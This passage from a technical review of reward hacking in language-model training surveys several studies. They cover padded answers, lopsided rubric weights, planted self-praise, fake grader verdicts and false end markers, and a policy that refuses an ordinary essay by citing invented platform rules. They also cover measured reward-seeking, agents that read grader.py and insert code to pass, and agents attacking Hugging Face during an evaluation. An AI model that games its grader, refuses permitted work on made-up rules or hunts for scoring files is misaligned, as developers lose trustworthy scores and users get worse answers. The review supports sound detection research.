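An answer can no longer collect points from several rules at once. Text similarity also falls as the answer gets longer, because it depends on how many characters must change to turn one text into the other. Padding a known answer therefore now lowers its score. The padded answer about rheumatic fever has a similarity of about 0.21 and would get 0.92 at level 1 or 0.79 at level 2, while the short answer gets 1.00.

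The prompt still has no rule for an answer that lists several possibilities. The three-diagnosis answer would score nearly 0.8 if the grader put it at level 2, well above the 0.50 for a single guess. At level 3 it would score a little over 0.4, and the policy would do better to guess. Whether hedging scores higher than guessing therefore depends on a judgment that the prompt leaves to the grader. OpenAI acknowledges that some verbosity remained after training with the new prompt.

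OpenAI reports that this second run raised the average score on the test questions from about 0.67 to 0.72. Both scores came from the same grader and prompt that supplied the reward. As with the HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*, part of the rise may therefore come from the policy adapting to its grader, and testing on new questions doesn't rule that out.

The guide also contains a second measure, apparently by accident. It lists scores for some of the trained policy's imperfect answers as if they came from the new grader, but they match the old string-matching program. For example, "carotid duplex ultrasound" gets 0.5525 against the reference "carotid doppler", which is the program's weight of 0.85 multiplied by a text similarity of 0.65, whereas the new grader's prompt specifies rounding to three decimals. A chart comparing the policy before and after training seems to use the old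 program's scores too. Its top band, which under that program contains only exact matches, fell from 24 answers out of 100 to 20. This offers no independent support for the reported gain, though it doesn't show that the policy got worse at medicine, because string matching also lowers the score for harmless rewording.

### Exploits found in training and attacks designed by researchers

Training produced the opening phrases, the lone bracket, the gibberish and the padding. Researchers designed many of the other test strings, such as fake system messages, so a grader's failure on them doesn't show that a policy would write them. Zhao and colleagues also searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to their known exploits and found, for example, that GPT-4o accepted "mental process" as the answer to 16% of the word problems.

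*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes evidence of exploits from both deliberate search and ordinary training. In the search, researchers used a grader's output probabilities to find tokens that fooled it. These tokens pushed the false-positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of grader and dataset. More realistic tokens, added to the end of a response, produced rates of 27.5% to 58% on graders based on Llama and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma. In ordinary training against a yes-or-no grader, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses that took over within about 170 steps. The other five didn't, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a grader is safe.

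Designed attacks can overstate the danger, but testing a grader with only a fixed list of strings can miss exploits. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of responses. Testing with a list of brackets and opening phrases would not have revealed the padding in OpenAI's example, because the padded answers were fluent and often contained the right diagnosis.

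There is little evidence on newer graders, and it is mixed. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested two open models that Qwen released in 2026, using 14 strings, 471 mathematics problems and a prompt that omitted the question. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on 84.7% of the problems and almost none of the other strings. Qwen3.8-27B never accepted "{", and its highest acceptance rate for any string was 1.5%, for "Thought process:". Upgrading from the first to the second would have closed a serious loophole, but two models are too few to show that later graders are generally safer. The closed models that Zhao and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, so we can't assume that today's leading models have similar rates.

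## Exploits of graders that score open-ended work

Open-ended questions, such as how to manage a chronic illness, have no single correct answer, so the grader scores responses against a rubric or its own standard of quality. Most exploits in this kind of training are full-length responses that resemble good work, which makes them harder to notice than a response that is only a bracket.

A rubric score can rise without the answers improving, either because the grader marks unmet criteria as met or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, as *Rubrics as Rewards* had, and an otherwise identical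 run used the stronger open model GPT-OSS-120B.

As a reference standard, the researchers had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics to the same responses. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with this panel's majority verdict on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92% of criteria in both subjects.

### Criteria the response didn't meet

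Every 25 training iterations, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met, and calculated how much of that credit the whole panel rejected:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If the grader newly credits criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects only the one worth 3, the rate is 30%.

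| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rising rate doesn't necessarily mean that the policy is exploiting the grader more. When real progress slows, fewer correct credits enter the calculation, but a noisy grader still credits some criteria by mistake, so the share of mistakes rises. The scores are better evidence. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept rising, but the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36.

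HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as its grader, showed a similar pattern. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper's text gives the loss as a quarter. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%. Training with the weaker grader still improved the policy overall, but by less than training with the stronger one, and the weaker grader didn't indicate when to stop training. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

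The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of responses labelled by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' labels about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may have been correct.

To find out what the graders were getting wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 rejected credits, and sorted the explanations into three groups:

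- In 36% of cases, the response met only part of the criterion. It might name a symptom but not its cause when the criterion required both.
- In 35%, the grader credited something that the response had left unsaid.
- In 29%, the grader accepted a related claim, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The grading prompt already included an instruction to reject a criterion if any part was missing, yet a third of all the mistakes came from accepting a two-part requirement when only half of it was met. Writing each part as a separate criterion might work better. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both. This suggests that rubric grading is difficult in general, though having one model explain all the mistakes may have made them look more alike.

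### Rubrics that reward saying more

A better grader can't enforce a requirement that isn't in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's responses on 500 prompts with those of the final policy from the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

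Those percentages include prompts on which one of the comparisons was a tie. Without ties, 432 prompts remain. The trained policy won 373 of them with the rubric, and the untrained model won 355 without it. On 304 prompts, or 70%, the panel chose the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained model without it. The panel's ratings without the rubric show what had changed:

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Untrained model | Trained policy |
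|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is how the rubrics are weighted. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria by what each one checks. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

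| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
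| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Training raised the average rubric score by 13.5 points out of 100, almost entirely through criteria that reward the presence of particular content. The untrained model got only about 4.4 points from the criteria that penalize errors and unwanted content, so the policy could have lost all of those points and still scored much higher than before training.

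Weights like these are easy to choose by accident, because an expert can list what a good answer should contain but not every way an answer could go wrong. Here is an invented rubric for the question "Why is the sky blue?" A short answer explains that air scatters blue light more than red and names the effect. A long answer adds sections on sunsets, violet light and other planets, but it also falsely states that reflection from the sea makes the sky bluer and that the daytime sky on Mars is blue.

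| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that air scatters blue light more than red | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Names Rayleigh scattering | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why sunsets are red | 3 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the sky isn't violet | 3 | No | Yes |
| Compares the sky on another planet | 2 | No | Yes |
| Uses headings | 2 | No | Yes |
| Contains no false statements | 2 | Yes | No |
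| Reward | | 10/20 = 0.50 | 18/20 = 0.90 |

The long answer scores much higher even though the grader has made no mistakes. The answer already lost the 2 points for accuracy because of its error about the sea, so the false statement about Mars loses no more points and gains 2 for comparing planets. If a GRPO group contained four answers of each kind, the long ones would get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1. The algorithm would then make every token of the long answers more likely, including the false statements.

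Deducting 5 points for each false statement would reduce the long answer's reward to 0.40, below the short one's. But the grader would have to identify the false statements, which is harder than checking whether an answer mentions Mars.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' run, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As responses to a prompt met more of the criteria that reward including particular content, they contained more claims and more false claims, though the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy may therefore have become no less accurate per sentence, but a patient reading the whole answer would encounter more errors.

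Several things weaken the result. The prompt for judging without the rubric wasn't neutral, because the researchers used it to instruct the panel to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. A prompt that emphasized thoroughness might have produced a smaller margin. The researchers also trained only one policy in each setting and didn't retrain it with a rebalanced rubric, so they haven't shown that the weights caused the decline.

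When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, the effect was weaker. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained policy on 68% of questions when it had the rubric and the untrained model on 57% when it didn't. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The researchers consider the weaker effect consistent with HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on errors and unwanted content. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain why its answers declined less. A more likely reason is that its answers to these questions also grew less, to 1.7 times their original length.

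The measured rate of exploitation can depend heavily on the gold check. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics written by language models would reward deliberately deceptive answers over honest ones. With one fixed checking setup, the deceptive answers exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. In a further test on 45 rubrics from one model, the answers and grades stayed the same and only the gold check changed. The rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on the check used.

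Some researchers have tried to fix rubrics directly. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step.

### Self-praise and other planted preferences

Graders can also reward things that no rubric mentions, including self-certification, in which a response claims to be good. Wang and colleagues ran eight experiments, each with one planted preference: certain words, a rigid layout, warm closing phrases or self-praise. They tested each preference on medical questions and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. One of the eight used the self-praise bonus that lowered a policy's HealthBench score.

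Each planted feature earned a bonus of 0.5. The researchers recorded the bonus separately from the rubric score, so they could date the start of exploitation. They defined the start as the first step where both the average bonus and the feature's share of top-scoring responses passed set thresholds. The policy exploited the preference in six of the eight experiments.

| Task and planted preference | Exploitation began | Odds ratio | Test score after training |
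|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions: layout | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions: self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Medical: warm closings | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medical: certain words | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Medical: self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

Training without a planted preference gave test scores of 33.3 on instructions and 47.4 on medical questions. The policy scored lower whenever it exploited a planted preference, and all three preferences exploited on the instruction tasks left it below its starting score of 31.7.

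The odds ratio compares how often a feature appeared in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses. In both sets of tasks, features with higher ratios were exploited earlier, plausibly because training reinforces everything in a successful response, including habits that merely accompany good work. Self-praise was more common in poor responses, so the rubric part of the reward initially worked against it. It still spread eventually, though not noticeably until after step 400, and it did the most damage in both sets of tasks.

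The evidence for this pattern is six runs with one small policy. Two experiments showed no exploitation. The researchers suspect that the policy in those experiments produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus, as low exposure would predict.

Once exploitation began, the share of responses containing the planted feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The planted layout spread much more slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the layout correctly 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A developer therefore has more time to notice an exploit that is difficult for the model to write.

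*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports self-certification in training without a planted bonus. The policy increasingly wrote that its response satisfied the rubric, even when a requested derivation was missing, and the grader could still give it a high score. The grader often gave full marks to every response to a prompt, so GRPO had no signal favoring the ones that contained the derivation. When the researchers regraded the responses with a prompt designed to catch this shortcut, the average score fell from 0.83.

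### Finding the start of exploitation in a log

Wang and colleagues also built an agent, a language model with tools, to find where exploitation begins. It sees only what a developer would have in an ordinary run: the step number, prompt, response, rubric and total score. It works in stages:

1. Compare responses from early and late in training.
2. Propose a habit that may have become more common, and write code to measure it.
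3. Check the steps in between to narrow down when it began to spread.
4. Read high-scoring responses from that period, then report a step with evidence, or report nothing if no explanation holds up.

The best version detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates differed from the reference steps by an average of 20 steps. Five estimates were within 16 steps of the reference, but the one for the layout run was 82 steps late. The change in that run was so gradual that its estimated start ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on the threshold.

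A general coding agent using the same underlying model was off by 198 steps in total. A simpler monitor, which examined three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed three of the six cases, and giving it the scores didn't help. The monitor judged each step separately, so it could easily miss a change such as nearly every response gaining a polite closing phrase, which looks harmless in any one response.

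All six runs contained exploitation, so these results don't measure false alarms. Each run had a single planted preference, which is probably easier to identify than a mixture of natural ones. The agent read the logs after training finished and used late responses to work out what to look for. The agent could help a developer choose an earlier version of the policy to restore, but the experiment doesn't show that it would raise an alarm in time to stop a run.

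### Graders that reason and graders that don't

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested whether reasoning makes a grader harder to exploit. Their gold grader was gpt-oss-120b, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used as their stronger training grader. It scored responses to a wide range of requests on a scale of 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 graders to reproduce its scores.

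Some of the small graders learned to output only the score. Others first learned to imitate the gold grader's written reasoning and then trained further using GRPO, with higher rewards for scores closer to the gold grader's. Liu and colleagues then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these graders for up to 1,200 steps.

Policies exploited all the graders that didn't reason. The policies' training rewards climbed, mostly to the maximum of 9, while their scores from the gold grader rose at first and then fell sharply. A larger grader delayed the decline and raised the peak, but neither a larger grader nor a KL penalty prevented the decline. With the four- and eight-billion-parameter reasoning graders, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

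| Training grader | Agreement with the gold grader (100 is perfect) | Gold scores of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold grader | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying the gold grader's | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold grader | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold grader | 89.3 | Kept rising |

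Here too, a grader's results on a fixed test poorly predicted how well it would work in training. The 4B grader that copied the gold grader's reasoning agreed with the gold grader less than either 14B grader did, but policies trained with the 4B grader got much higher gold scores.

Graders that learned to reason without the gold grader's examples were still exploited, much like graders that didn't reason. Shorter reasoning also gave worse results. A grader that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning led to more exploitation than one that averaged 200, and both did worse than one that averaged 982.

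By the usual standard, the long-reasoning graders had solved the problem, since a stronger model confirmed the gains. The researchers then read the responses.

### Refusals that cite invented rules

One request was for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The trained Llama 3.1 8B policy refused the request, claiming that the platform's rules prohibited it. It then added a line marking the end of the response and a note praising the refusal. After that, it invented platform rules that banned essays, personal development plans and texts of 350 words, and repeated that the refusal was correct.

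The gold grader gave this a 9. It treated the invented rules as real and concluded that refusing was the right response. Liu and colleagues read 100 of the policy's responses and found the same strategy throughout.

The grading prompt already included instructions to treat everything between two markers as the response and to give a very poor score to anything crafted to win a high one. The gold grader still failed to detect this trick, even after the prompt was rewritten several times to target it.

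The strategy also worked on a different grader model with a different grading method. On Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing questions, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and o4-mini at 79.8%, but only 39.1% on the harder technical questions. The other two policies scored lower on this benchmark, so the exploit also depends on the starting model.

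In another experiment, the researchers trained the Llama policy with a reasoning grader that chose the better of two responses. That policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions, nearly matching OpenAI's o3. It again used false end markers and self-praise, and it also added requirements to the user's request that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as part of the request and marked the other response down for ignoring them. Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem on an earlier Arena-Hard test. A policy trained to praise itself on instruction tasks scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for one trained without the planted preference.

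### Responses that imitate the grader's verdict

A response can also imitate the grader's verdict. For example, it might end with "Evaluation: all criteria met, 10/10" in the format the grader is supposed to use. Unlike self-certification, in which the policy praises its response in its own voice, verdict imitation presents the praise as the result of grading.

A policy can exploit a grader by writing a fake assessment into its response. This can work because the grader receives its instructions and the response as one stream of text. If the response appears to end early, the grader may read the fake assessment as one that someone has already made. The exploit can also work if the grader quotes the response before giving its own score and the parser takes the first rating it finds, because the rating the policy wrote then becomes the reward.

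In Liu and colleagues' refusal example, the policy wrote that its response "correctly refused the task, gave a clear reason, and offered alternatives". The gold grader repeated this planted assessment almost word for word in its reasoning before giving the 9. The false end marker didn't match the one in the grading prompt, so the imitation didn't have to be exact.

### Why a stronger grader's approval isn't proof

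Developers often check for exploitation by having a stronger grader rescore the responses. The logic follows from treating a score as the sum of quality, bias and noise. If noise averages out, the changes in the two scores during training are:

change in training score = change in quality + change in the training grader's bias

change in gold score = change in quality + change in the gold grader's bias

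Subtracting one grader's score from the other's removes quality and leaves the difference between their biases. A growing gap shows only the errors the graders don't share. Suppose quality falls by 2 points and a new trick adds 5 points with both graders. Both scores rise by 3, the gap stays at zero, and the run looks like a success. *Rubric Dropout* includes a large gap of this kind in its definition of reward hacking. By that definition, a policy whose invented rules fooled both graders equally would not count as hacking.

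Copying the gold grader's reasoning may have made such shared errors more likely. A small grader that learns to reason like the gold grader can also acquire its weaknesses, and the policy can then find them without being trained against the gold grader. This would explain why exploits of the other small graders didn't work on the gold grader. The researchers didn't test whether the small graders had inherited particular errors, so this explanation is an inference.

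It also makes the good results for GPT-OSS-120B in Mahmoud and colleagues' study less reassuring. Their main runs ended by about step 475, while the rapid rise in gold scores in the Meta and Yale study came after step 700. The two studies used different tasks and training settings, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but a longer run might have exposed the same weakness.

A gold grader from another company should reduce the overlap, and GPT-4.1 was a weak test of this because OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b. But using a grader from another company doesn't remove the overlap. Zhou trained a Gemma model from Google on its own verdicts about primary-school mathematics problems. In three of five runs, the Gemma model accepted far more of its own answers after training, while the share that were correct stayed near 24%. When Zhou had a Qwen model from Alibaba regrade the answers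 from two of those runs, the share of wrong answers that the Qwen model accepted rose from 35% to 62% in one and 64% in the other.

Different graders can also make the same error because they share instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of three models from three companies still preferred the longer, less accurate medical answers when it used the training grader's rubric. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the shorter, more accurate answers. A gold check should therefore use a different prompt from the training grader as well as a different model.

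Zhou could detect the exploitation because each mathematics problem had a known answer, but Liu and colleagues had no answer key and found the refusals by reading the responses. Reading even a few dozen would have revealed the problem, since the policy was declining to write an ordinary essay.

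## Models that aim at the grader instead of the task

A policy can learn to write a lone "{" or to praise its own answers without any information about its grader, and such a habit changes only after the rewards change. A policy could also score well by working out what its grader rewards and producing it. The two policies may write identical responses during training, but the second can change its behaviour as soon as its information about the grader changes, before it receives any new reward.

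*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking, and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper is a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. The researchers change the model's belief about what the grader rewards and record how far its behaviour shifts to match. They use "grader" broadly, to include the scoring of safety tests and the monitoring of released models.

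*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a post about the study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), gives a simple example. A version of o3 from late in its training received a prompt that asked for a random odd number but also contained a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this behavior occurs.

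### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The easiest test is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, reverse it, and see whether the model's behaviour also reverses. Højmark and colleagues found this test unreliable because a model may recognize the statement as a test. When the user's message contained the conflicting preferences, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader's coding style by 19 to 40 percentage points. After the researchers added one odd line of metadata to the message, GPT-5.5 slightly favoured the other style. In one transcript, its output raised the possibility that the grader's preference was a trap.

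The researchers therefore trained the information into the model's parameters. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, continues training on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, that treat a false claim as fact. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it, so that the model could not simply copy the behaviour.

One false claim isn't enough. Suppose the documents say that OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and the model starts writing them. It may be following the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues removed this ambiguity by setting the grader against another party. One copy of the model trained on documents in which the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred ordinary loops,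 and a second copy trained on the reverse. Each copy saw about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens. The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the grader prefers loops)

If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of 0, and one that always followed the users would have a gap of −100. The researchers repeated the test with two other harmless choices, quotation mark type and error-handling style. They also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and a fictional EU law.

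The researchers checked the method by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please one known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps identified the right party every time. On three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing lean towards the grader. Whatever the cause, the size of a single gap is hard to interpret. Comparing versions of one model is safer, because any slant in the documents affects all of them.

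Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, provided an independent check. Redwood had trained them on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap was 15 points compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught at least gpt-oss-120b something broader than editing tests.

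### How the effect grew during o3's training

The main experiment used four model checkpoints saved from early to late in a reinforcement learning run for o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint on different sets of documents and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

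On average across those tasks, the grader's lead over users, leadership and the EU law grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, but results were mixed on two of the other sets.

A later checkpoint might simply remember the documents better. The small changes in the other gaps are evidence against this, but not decisive evidence. A model that gave users and leadership equal weight would show no gap between them, however well it remembered both. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations, including longer reasoning and less believable documents, and concluded that none accounted for the increase.

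The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In the promise task, the model needs a restricted tool to finish its work but must first promise a supervisor not to use it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and leadership that demanded honesty. The other set swapped what the grader and leadership wanted. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

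| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so a grader that rewarded finishing the task changed little. A grader that rewarded honesty greatly reduced broken promises, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint could therefore look very honest in a test if it expected the grader to reward honesty, and behave quite differently elsewhere.

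A second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. But the evidence for growth over training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. The documents about honesty also described situations much like the promise task.

### What the study doesn't claim about intention

Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward seeking covers a model whether the grader's approval is its final goal or serves a further purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. Their measurement can't distinguish the two cases, and they make no claim about why a model seeks reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a post from Apollo, suggests that current models probably try to please graders without ulterior motives.

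They also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies by task. The same model might follow its grader closely in coding and hardly at all in ordinary conversation.

A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of what it intends. The o3 checkpoints mentioned their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts on tasks designed to elicit reward-seeking. But the reasoning was often long and moved between several guesses about the task's purpose, and the researchers could rarely tell which thought had led to the final action. Models can also act on information about a grader without mentioning it.

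The model's motive matters less for designing a grader than for predicting what the model will do after release. Whatever the motive, the model may use anything it can learn about how the grader works.

### Keeping the grading record out of the policy's reach

A leaked grading prompt can speed up exploitation, because the policy no longer has to find a flaw by chance. Suppose a grader accepts a flawed pattern 90% of the time, but the policy writes it only once in 10,000 responses. With 256 responses per step, the pattern would be rewarded about 0.02 times per step and would probably never spread. If the policy could read the grading prompt, spot the flaw and write the pattern in 10% of its responses, the pattern would be rewarded about 23 times per step.

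Policies that can run commands on a computer may search for this information. On five sets of tasks designed to elicit reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints searched for grading scripts, rubrics or similar files in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts. Højmark and colleagues caution that a search doesn't by itself establish an intent to cheat. In one transcript, though, a model found that a hidden file, grader.py, checked for a certain piece of text-processing code. The model then inserted that code into a program that had no use for it. Redwood's cheating version of gpt-oss-120b gave no usable answer to 23 of 96 plain chat questions about coding preferences, typically because it tried to consult a repository, website or other source that it couldn't reach.

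A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some also worked hard to defeat a check that the scorer didn't make, so even a mistaken belief about a scorer can affect how agents behave.

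This complicates the record-keeping that makes a reward reproducible, because the developer has to save the full grader configuration and every verdict where the policy can't read them. It is safest to run the grader and store its records on a separate machine that the policy's tools can't reach.

The policy's own prompt can also leak grading information. Training data often stores each question in the same row as its rubric and reference answer, so a program that inserts the whole row into the prompt gives the policy all three. Building the prompt from a short list of permitted fields is safer. Before the run, the developer can also search for rubric text in the finished prompts and in any files the policy can open.

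Old verdicts need the same protection, even those that correctly rejected an exploit. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. These agents weren't in training, but a policy that could read its own grading log would see similar examples.

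Even when grading details are kept secret, the policy's prompt has to include the requirements of the task, such as an instruction to answer in a single phrase. The policy doesn't need the points for each criterion or the format of the verdict, and including the format would make it easier for the policy to write a convincing imitation verdict into a response.

Researchers who want others to reproduce their work must eventually publish the grading prompt. They can keep it secret until after the run by first publishing only its digest, unless the text is so predictable that someone could guess it and check the guess against the digest. The risk that a published prompt could later end up in other models' training data seems a poor reason to withhold it. The synthetic documents show that such text can affect behaviour, but one prompt among trillions of tokens should have far less effect than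 thousands of documents written to convey a single claim.

Hiding the record removes only one source of information. The policy that learned to write "Thought Process:" did so from rewards alone, and a capable model can also guess what a grader checks. Højmark and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a safety report that Anthropic published with the model. It describes early training versions that guessed what a hypothetical grader would probably check and adjusted their output to suit.

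### Cheating in released models

In the same system card, a monitor that read the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. This is a rough estimate of how common such awareness is. It doesn't measure cheating, because a model can represent a grader and still do the task properly.

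Published cheating rates vary widely. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that, on average over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures cover much more than grader exploitation. Gray Swan counts tampering with a scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, or crossing a boundary on the way. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A low rate in such tests is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often a policy will find the flaws in a particular grading prompt.

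The rates also depend on the tasks. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded cheating in 12.6% of 475 cybersecurity runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% with Claude Opus 4.7. AISI counted a shortcut to the goal as cheating if the rules banned it or it fell outside the task's scope. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate in Gray Swan's tests was 1.1%, but the two tests are too different to show that OpenAI's models have improved.

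Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. AISI found that models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. The models often said the action was allowed, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules.

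## Detecting exploitation and limiting it with a fixed grader

Models often deny or excuse their own cheating, so a developer needs evidence that doesn't come from the policy itself. Auditing exposure before the run shows which known flaws to watch for. During the run, the developer can compare the reward with a gold check, a more trusted measure of quality that the policy never trains on. Neither step changes the grader, so the rewards stay reproducible.

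### Comparing the reward with a gold check

The simplest warning sign is a widening gap between the two scores. If the gold check can label single responses as right or wrong, the developer can also measure how well the grader still separates them. Kenton and colleagues did this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), and treated a fall in it as the sign of exploitation. The MCC is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts have nothing to do with correctness:

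MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

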